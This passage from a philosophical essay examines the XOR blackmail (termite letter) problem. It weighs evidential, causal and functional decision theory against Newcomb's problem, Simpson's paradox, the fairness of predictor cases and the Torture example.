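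They also claim that the tickle defence has no force here, because what matters is what John actually chooses and not what he feels beforehand. This is true as long as he is certain that he always chooses alike. His certainty does the same job as a predictor that foresees even the homeowner's slips. They say that the case still works if he is less than certain, but then the defence may have more force. If John knew that he was inclined to keep his money, he could regard a sudden payment as a fluke that reveals nothing about the other round. (They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict.)

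A better reason to prefer Torture is that EDT's usual defence fails there. Evidentialists say that people who act as EDT recommends do better than others in the same situation. This is true of the letter if we compare only people who receive it. It is false of Torture, because 83.9% of both payers and non-payers who ever see a red light face torture. Payers do better only if we count red lights instead of people, and only because they cause more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore use Ahmed and Price's argument for one-boxing as an objection to EDT. Everyone can see that non-payers do better on average, so EDT recommends that John choose an option that foreseeably does worse.

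Whether he is behaving like an ostrich depends on what that means. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed, in a 2021 book, distinguishes several senses of the word. Some apply to every standard theory, and others don't apply even to EDT. Ahmed prefers to reserve the word for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that anything is wonderful. The homeowner isn't an ostrich by this standard either, since after paying a perfect predictor she correctly believes that she has no termites. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT wouldn't have anyone take the pill and don't want to argue over the definition. They think paying for such news is a mistake whatever one calls it, and whether it is a mistake seems more important than the label.

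### What the letter adds

An evidential agent who chose a policy before observing anything would refuse to pay the blackmailer. Choosing a policy in advance may or may not solve the other cases.

| Case | What links the act to the bad outcome | Does choosing a policy first prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | A common cause | No |
| Cosmic ray | The agent's expectation of her own act | Only if the ray can't alter the policy |
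| Termite letter | A letter that depends on both termites and forecast | Yes |
| Baseball bets | An announcement that depends on both bet and game | Yes |
| Box and light | A light that depends on both contents and forecast | Yes |
| Torture | Red lights that depend on both the coin and earlier payments | Yes |

Before any light flashes, for instance, John's probability of torture is 50% under either policy, so he would plan to keep his dollar. In each of the last four cases, the agent observes something that her own choice helps to explain. Like the letter, these cases therefore leave open whether EDT goes wrong by treating acts as evidence or by updating on the observation before choosing. The smoking lesion would more clearly suggest that the error is treating acts as evidence, but it is also the example that EDT's critics have most reason to give up.

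The letter is the simplest case in this group. The homeowner makes one choice, remembers everything, knows what time it is, and doesn't have to guess what she will do later. If the predictor is perfect, paying also changes her probability of termites from 100% to 0%, whereas John's dollar improves his chances by about three percentage points. These features make the letter easier to reason about, but they also make paying more tempting.

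The letter and Torture support each other because they are odd in different ways. Anyone who attributes the homeowner's payment to the blackmailer's peculiar powers still has to explain why John pays when there is no predictor, and attributing John's payment to his memory loss leaves the homeowner's unexplained, since her memory is intact.

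## Is it irrational to pay?

Critics of EDT use the termite letter in an argument with three premises:

1. Under EDT, a homeowner who receives the letter should pay.
2. Paying is irrational.
3. A correct theory of rational choice never prescribes an irrational act.

If all three are true, EDT is not the correct theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein) concludes from the scandal version that EDT does not always identify the best available action. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares) looks for problems that should be "uncontroversially fatal" to EDT and CDT, and uses the letter as its example against EDT.

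Evidentialists can question the first premise, since an agent who knows her own disposition, or who chooses her policy before the letter comes, may refuse to pay. The third premise is close to a definition, but Isaacs and Levinstein remark that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard, and that almost any verdict has some fairly natural justification. A pluralist might therefore say that "rational" has a causal sense and an evidential sense, and that the argument shifts from one to the other. But the homeowner must still either send the money or keep it, so most of the dispute is about the second premise.

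### Two reasons for refusing

Causal theorists think paying is irrational because it has no effect on whether the house has termites and leaves the homeowner $1,000 poorer either way. Functional theorists can add that payers have an expected loss of $100,900, compared with $100,000 for refusers.

The causal argument for refusing and a comparison of average losses can support opposite choices. Suppose the predictor writes to everyone and puts termites in the houses of people it expects to refuse, and no other houses have termites. When the letter arrives, a house either already has termites or doesn't, and paying can't change that, so the causal argument still supports refusing. But payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each, so the averages support paying.

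Levinstein and Soares use both reasons, saying that paying makes things worse whether or not there is an infestation, and that people's willingness to pay such blackmailers doesn't change how often they get termites. However, later in the same paper they recommend an act that is worse than the alternatives whatever the facts are. In their Death on Olympus case, Death has predicted where the agent will be and will go there. If she is somewhere else, she will live forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

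Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain. If he is on Olympus, for instance, she would get $1,000 in a city and only $500 on Olympus. But if Death never errs, she will get $500 by climbing and nothing by going to a city. Levinstein and Soares say she should climb, and EDT gives the same answer. So they don't think it is always irrational to choose an act that costs money whatever the facts are. They can say that Death's location depends on the agent's decision procedure and that whether there are termites does not. That distinction is defensible, but it comes from FDT, and an evidentialist has no independent reason to accept it.

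A causal theorist can't consistently object to paying on the ground that payers do worse on average. In Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes do much worse on average than people who take one, and she considers this irrelevant to which choice is rational.

In a note, Greene mentions a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that causal and functional theorists can both accept. If an agent can tell that she would consider the same option best whatever full information revealed, she should choose that option now. A homeowner would keep her money whether she learned that she had termites or that she didn't. This is true even of an evidential agent, provided the predictor is slightly fallible, because once she knew whether she had termites, paying would give her no further evidence about it. The principle therefore recommends refusing to pay.

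Evidential agents already violate this principle in Newcomb's problem. They would take both boxes if they knew what was in box B, whatever it was, but they take only box B when they don't know. So an evidentialist has to reject the principle anyway. Rejecting it is harder in the case of the letter, because agents who violate the principle there end up poorer on average than those who follow it, whereas in Newcomb's problem they end up richer.

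Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that some readers may be tempted to pay, and hope that FDT's treatment of the case will make the temptation fade. This is awkward for a problem that should be uncontroversial, because readers who need FDT to persuade them that paying is irrational can't use that verdict as independent evidence for FDT.

### Comparing people who hold the letter

The best case for paying comes from looking only at people who get the letter. With a perfect predictor and the usual 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, the letter goes to the 900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. Here are the average losses by group.

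| Group | Payers lose | Refusers lose | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $100,900 | $100,000 | Refusers, by $900 |
| People who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Payers, by $999,000 |
| People who get no letter | $1,000,000 | $0 | Refusers, by $1,000,000 |
| People with termites | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Neither |
| People without termites | $1,000 | $0 | Refusers, by $1,000 |

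The homeowner, who belongs to the group in the second row, can defend paying with Ahmed and Price's argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Recipients who pay do better on average than recipients who refuse, and everyone can see this. So paying is foreseeably better, and a theory on which recipients should refuse is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Isaacs and Levinstein give the causal theorist's usual answer, that this compares the wrong people. Two-boxers do better among people who walk into a room with only $1,000 in it, and also among people who walk into a room with $1,001,000. One-boxers are richer because they tend to walk into rooms with more money, which the causal theorist considers irrelevant. Similarly, the payers who get the letter are better off than the refusers who get it because their houses are sounder.

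This is easier to see with a fallible predictor, because some payers and some refusers then get the letter in each kind of house. Here are the recipients when the predictor is right 90% of the time.

| Recipients | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| With termites | 10 people, who lose $1,001,000 each | 90 people, who lose $1,000,000 each |
| Without termites | 810 people, who lose $1,000 each | 90 people, who lose nothing |
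| All | 820 people, who lose about $13,200 on average | 180 people, who lose $500,000 on average |

Refusers do $1,000 better than payers both among recipients with termites and among those without, yet payers do far better overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A hospital that takes the most serious cases can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it is better at treating both serious and mild cases. A patient choosing between the hospitals should compare death rates among patients who were equally ill on arrival, since the choice of hospital doesn't affect how ill a patient is on arrival. For the same reason, a causal theorist compares payers and refusers whose houses are in the same condition.

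This is a good argument for refusing, but not everyone who wants to refuse can use it. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. People who take both boxes end up $1,000 better off whether box B is full or empty, but people who take only box B do far better overall. A one-boxer who doesn't group players by what is in B needs a further reason to group homeowners by whether they have termites.

### Does each side make the same comparison elsewhere?

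Each theory compares a different set of people, and uses its own kind of comparison in other problems too. This table adds the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the million before choosing.

| People compared | Newcomb's problem | The million is visible | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those for whom the facts outside their influence are the same (CDT) | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Refuse |
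| Those with the same evidence (EDT) | Take one box | Take both boxes | Pay |
| Everyone who deals with the predictor (FDT) | Take one box | Take one box | Refuse |

None of the three is inconsistent. However, someone might want to take one box when B is closed, take both when she can see the million, and refuse to pay for the letter. Each choice has some intuitive appeal, but no row of the table contains them all. She must either give one up or find another comparison that supports them all.

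A one-boxer can consistently refuse to pay, as FDT shows. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem everyone plays, so comparing the players is the same as comparing everyone the predictor considers. The two comparisons can give different results if the predictor invites only some people to play. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and it invites everyone who would take both boxes but only one in 10,000 of those who would take one. Among the players, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Among everyone the predictor considers, one-boxers get $100 on average and two-boxers get $1,000. An evidential agent who was invited would take one box, while a functional agent would take both, for the same reason that it refuses to pay for the letter.

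A serious objection to comparing only the people who get the letter is that whether someone gets it depends on whether she is a payer or a refuser. Suppose an experimenter randomly made some homeowners payers and others refusers, then discarded the results for everyone who got no letter. That would exclude 900 refusers who lost nothing and 100 payers who lost $1,000,000. The two groups had equal chances of termites at the start, but the people left in them would no longer have equal chances. Wells's objection to comparing people who had unequal opportunities applies here too, and this time it counts against the case for paying.

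An evidentialist can answer that the homeowner already has the letter, so she has no reason to care about the 900 refusers who never got one. If she had to care about them, she would also have to leave the visible $1,000 behind in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Functional theorists accept this consequence, but causal theorists don't, so they have to base their argument against paying on the claim that it can't affect the termites.

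### Success as the test

Greene offers a way to make these comparisons more precise. He thinks decision theorists should act like pharmaceutical scientists testing how well different medicines work. The theorists' experiments are thought experiments, and the results follow from the description of each problem. Theorists must control for anything that could distort the results, such as false beliefs. In Greene's view, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem often disagree about what the experiment should vary.

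He applies this approach to Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, but it is easy to extend to the letter:

- If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, refusing is better by $1,000.
- If the experimenter varies the act but lets the forecast vary with it, and looks only at people who hold the letter, paying is better by $999,000.
- If the experimenter varies the decision theory that people follow before the predictor examines them, a theory that recommends refusing is better by $900.

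EDT's defenders can use the second kind of experiment, but Greene points out that it would measure a correlation rather than an effect. He sees two main obstacles to relying on it. The first is that many people think rational decisions depend on what acts cause. The second is that the experiment would also count against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, unless some version of the tickle defence works.

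Greene prefers to vary the decision theory. He finds it odd to regard someone's rationality as a further hindrance to achieving her goals, like false beliefs or bad luck. If everyone had the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, we might expect the most rational people to do best. By this standard, EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate it, because evidential agents tend to end up poor when both boxes are transparent, and they do worse than refusers when the predictor sends termite letters.

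The test depends on when people adopt the theories, and Greene thinks the experiment should begin when an agent can adopt one. In Newcomb's problem, a theory that recommends taking one box does better if people adopt it before the prediction, but worse if they adopt it afterwards, when it can no longer affect what is in box B. With the letter, a theory that recommends refusing to pay does better in both cases, by $900 on average if people adopt it before the forecast and by $1,000 if they adopt it after receiving the letter.

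This won't persuade an evidentialist who doesn't judge theories by their effects. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest that the best way to argue against a sensible theory is to make its own standard of success look foolish. They think Newcomb's problem doesn't do this to EDT, because people who follow EDT's advice tend to end up rich.

XOR blackmail is a stronger objection to EDT when the demand is large. If the predictor asks for $999,999, recipients who pay end up only $1 better off than recipients who refuse. Across everyone, including people who never receive the letter, payers do worse than refusers by about $900,000 on average. EDT still recommends paying. An evidentialist can say that by the time the letter arrives, her choice concerns only that last dollar, since she can't go back and become a refuser with a sound house. But it is hard to admire a standard on which a $1 gain among recipients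 settles the matter. Many people will find paying more tempting when the demand is $1, although EDT recommends paying in both cases.

### Rational to pay but bad to be a payer

An evidentialist can admit that it is bad to be a payer and still claim that it is rational to pay. Causal theorists similarly agree that it is better to be disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they think that taking both is rational once the prediction has been made. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are situations in which people would be better off irrational, and the evidentialist could count the termite letter as one of them.

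A causal theorist can't reject this defence just because it separates rational acts from profitable dispositions. She has to say that paying is itself a bad act, because it costs $1,000 and achieves nothing. The evidentialist will reply that paying also provides excellent evidence, which returns them to their original disagreement.

The functional theorist objects to the defence itself, because she thinks that acting well means giving the output that does best wherever the procedure is run or predicted. The evidentialist can answer by reading FDT as a theory of commitment. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes this reading on the ground that FDT isn't "playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. The $900 would then show only that the evidentialist should commit herself to refusing, and the second premise would depend entirely on the causal reason.

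That would be a real gain for the evidentialist, but defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) have grounds to resist, since FDT tells a homeowner to refuse to pay even if they have made no commitment.

People who defend paying in online discussions also argue that a recipient can rule out two of the four combinations. Either she refuses and has termites, or she pays and has none, and the second is obviously better. If the predictor is perfect, they are right about what she knows, but it doesn't follow that she can choose whether to have termites. Critics of EDT agree that paying and having no termites is the better combination, but deny that she can bring it about by paying.

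The other argument is that an evidential agent who hears about the scheme in advance can bind herself to refuse. This limits how much a blackmailer could take from evidential agents in practice, but it doesn't help with the second premise, because the argument against EDT is about a homeowner who hasn't bound herself.

### Is the case fair?

If a demon fined everyone who believed in EDT, their losses would not be evidence against the theory. Greene excludes such cases by requiring that rewards and punishments not depend essentially on which theory an agent follows. He compares them to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who took a flu medicine. We could learn nothing about the medicine from those patients doing worse than the ones on a placebo.

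The letter is fair in the sense that the predictor's rule depends on whether there are termites and whether the homeowner will pay, but not on her reasons. A causal agent who was somehow disposed to pay would receive the same letters as an evidential agent and lose the same amount. Soares and Fallenstein devised the rule to make trouble for EDT, but that doesn't make it unfair, just as a difficult exam question isn't unfair to the students who get it wrong.

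But *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) argues that no decision theory can do at least as well as every other in all fair problems. For any theory, its schema produces a problem in which the theory's followers do worse than somebody else. Adding a special rule for that problem doesn't help, because the result is a new theory, for which the schema produces a new problem.

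A simple example makes this plausible. Someone hides $100 under one of two cups. She works out what theory T recommends in this situation and uses the cup that T's followers are less likely to pick, or the left one if they are equally likely to pick either. T's followers find the money at most half the time, while followers of some other theory find it every time. The rule refers to T, but everyone who picks the same cup gets the same result, whatever theory they follow. Improving T doesn't help, because the rule will then refer to the improved version.

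If every theory loses somewhere, the $900 loss can't refute EDT by itself. Critics need to show that it comes from a mistake in EDT rather than an unlucky choice of problem. The letter has some advantages over the cups for this purpose. Its rule doesn't refer to EDT or any other theory, so an agent who adopts CDT or FDT stops losing money to the predictor, and the set-up doesn't adapt to take it from her again. The loss can also be explained by the homeowner treating a correlation among recipients as a reason to act, though the two sides disagree about whether that is a mistake.

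### Is the letter too far-fetched to count?

The argument doesn't require that anyone ever receive such a letter. EDT is a theory about what it would be rational to do in any situation, and the third premise says that a correct theory *never* prescribes an irrational act, so a possible case is enough. The case doesn't need a superhuman predictor either, since an accuracy of just over 50% will do with the usual sums of money.

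A better version of the objection is that we form our sense of what is foolish in ordinary situations, so it may mislead us in strange ones. The dialogue *newcomb university* raises this worry in defence of CDT, using devices that look like electrical outlets. People who stick a finger in one usually get a shock, and people who refrain usually don't. A character called Causey sticks a finger in. Causey's defenders can say that this seems silly only because the device's appearance and fanciful construction lead readers to confuse it with an ordinary outlet. The dialogue also suggests a reply. Touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who do so usually get shocks and people who refrain don't, and the same is true of the device.

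An evidentialist can say something similar about the termite letter. It looks like a swindler's letter, and the name "blackmail" encourages people to think of someone they shouldn't give in to, so readers may refuse out of habit. But people who pay the predictor are less likely to have termites, which isn't true of people who pay an ordinary swindler. The critic replies that paying a swindler is foolish because the money does nothing for the house, and that this is equally true of paying the predictor. The evidentialist and the critic can both explain why we shouldn't pay swindlers, so we can't use our certainty about swindlers to decide which explanation to extend to the letter.

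The problem can be restated without any suggestion of extortion. Suppose an honest and accurate predictor knows who won yesterday's election, but the agent does not. The predictor sends her a message if and only if exactly one of these holds: her candidate lost, or she will respond by burning $1,000. Nobody gets the money and nobody is trying to exploit her. If she cares enough about the result, EDT still recommends burning the money, because recipients who burn it find that their candidate won. Most people would probably consider this at least as foolish as paying for the letter. If so, the name "blackmail" and the swindler's manner can't explain all of the resistance to paying.

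An evidentialist could still refuse to trust any intuition about accurate predictors and unusual messages. That would protect EDT from the objection based on the letter, but not from the one based on Torture, which involves no predictor. She would also have to stop using Newcomb's problem as evidence against CDT, and many evidentialists think the fact that one-boxers get the million is one of the best reasons to accept EDT.
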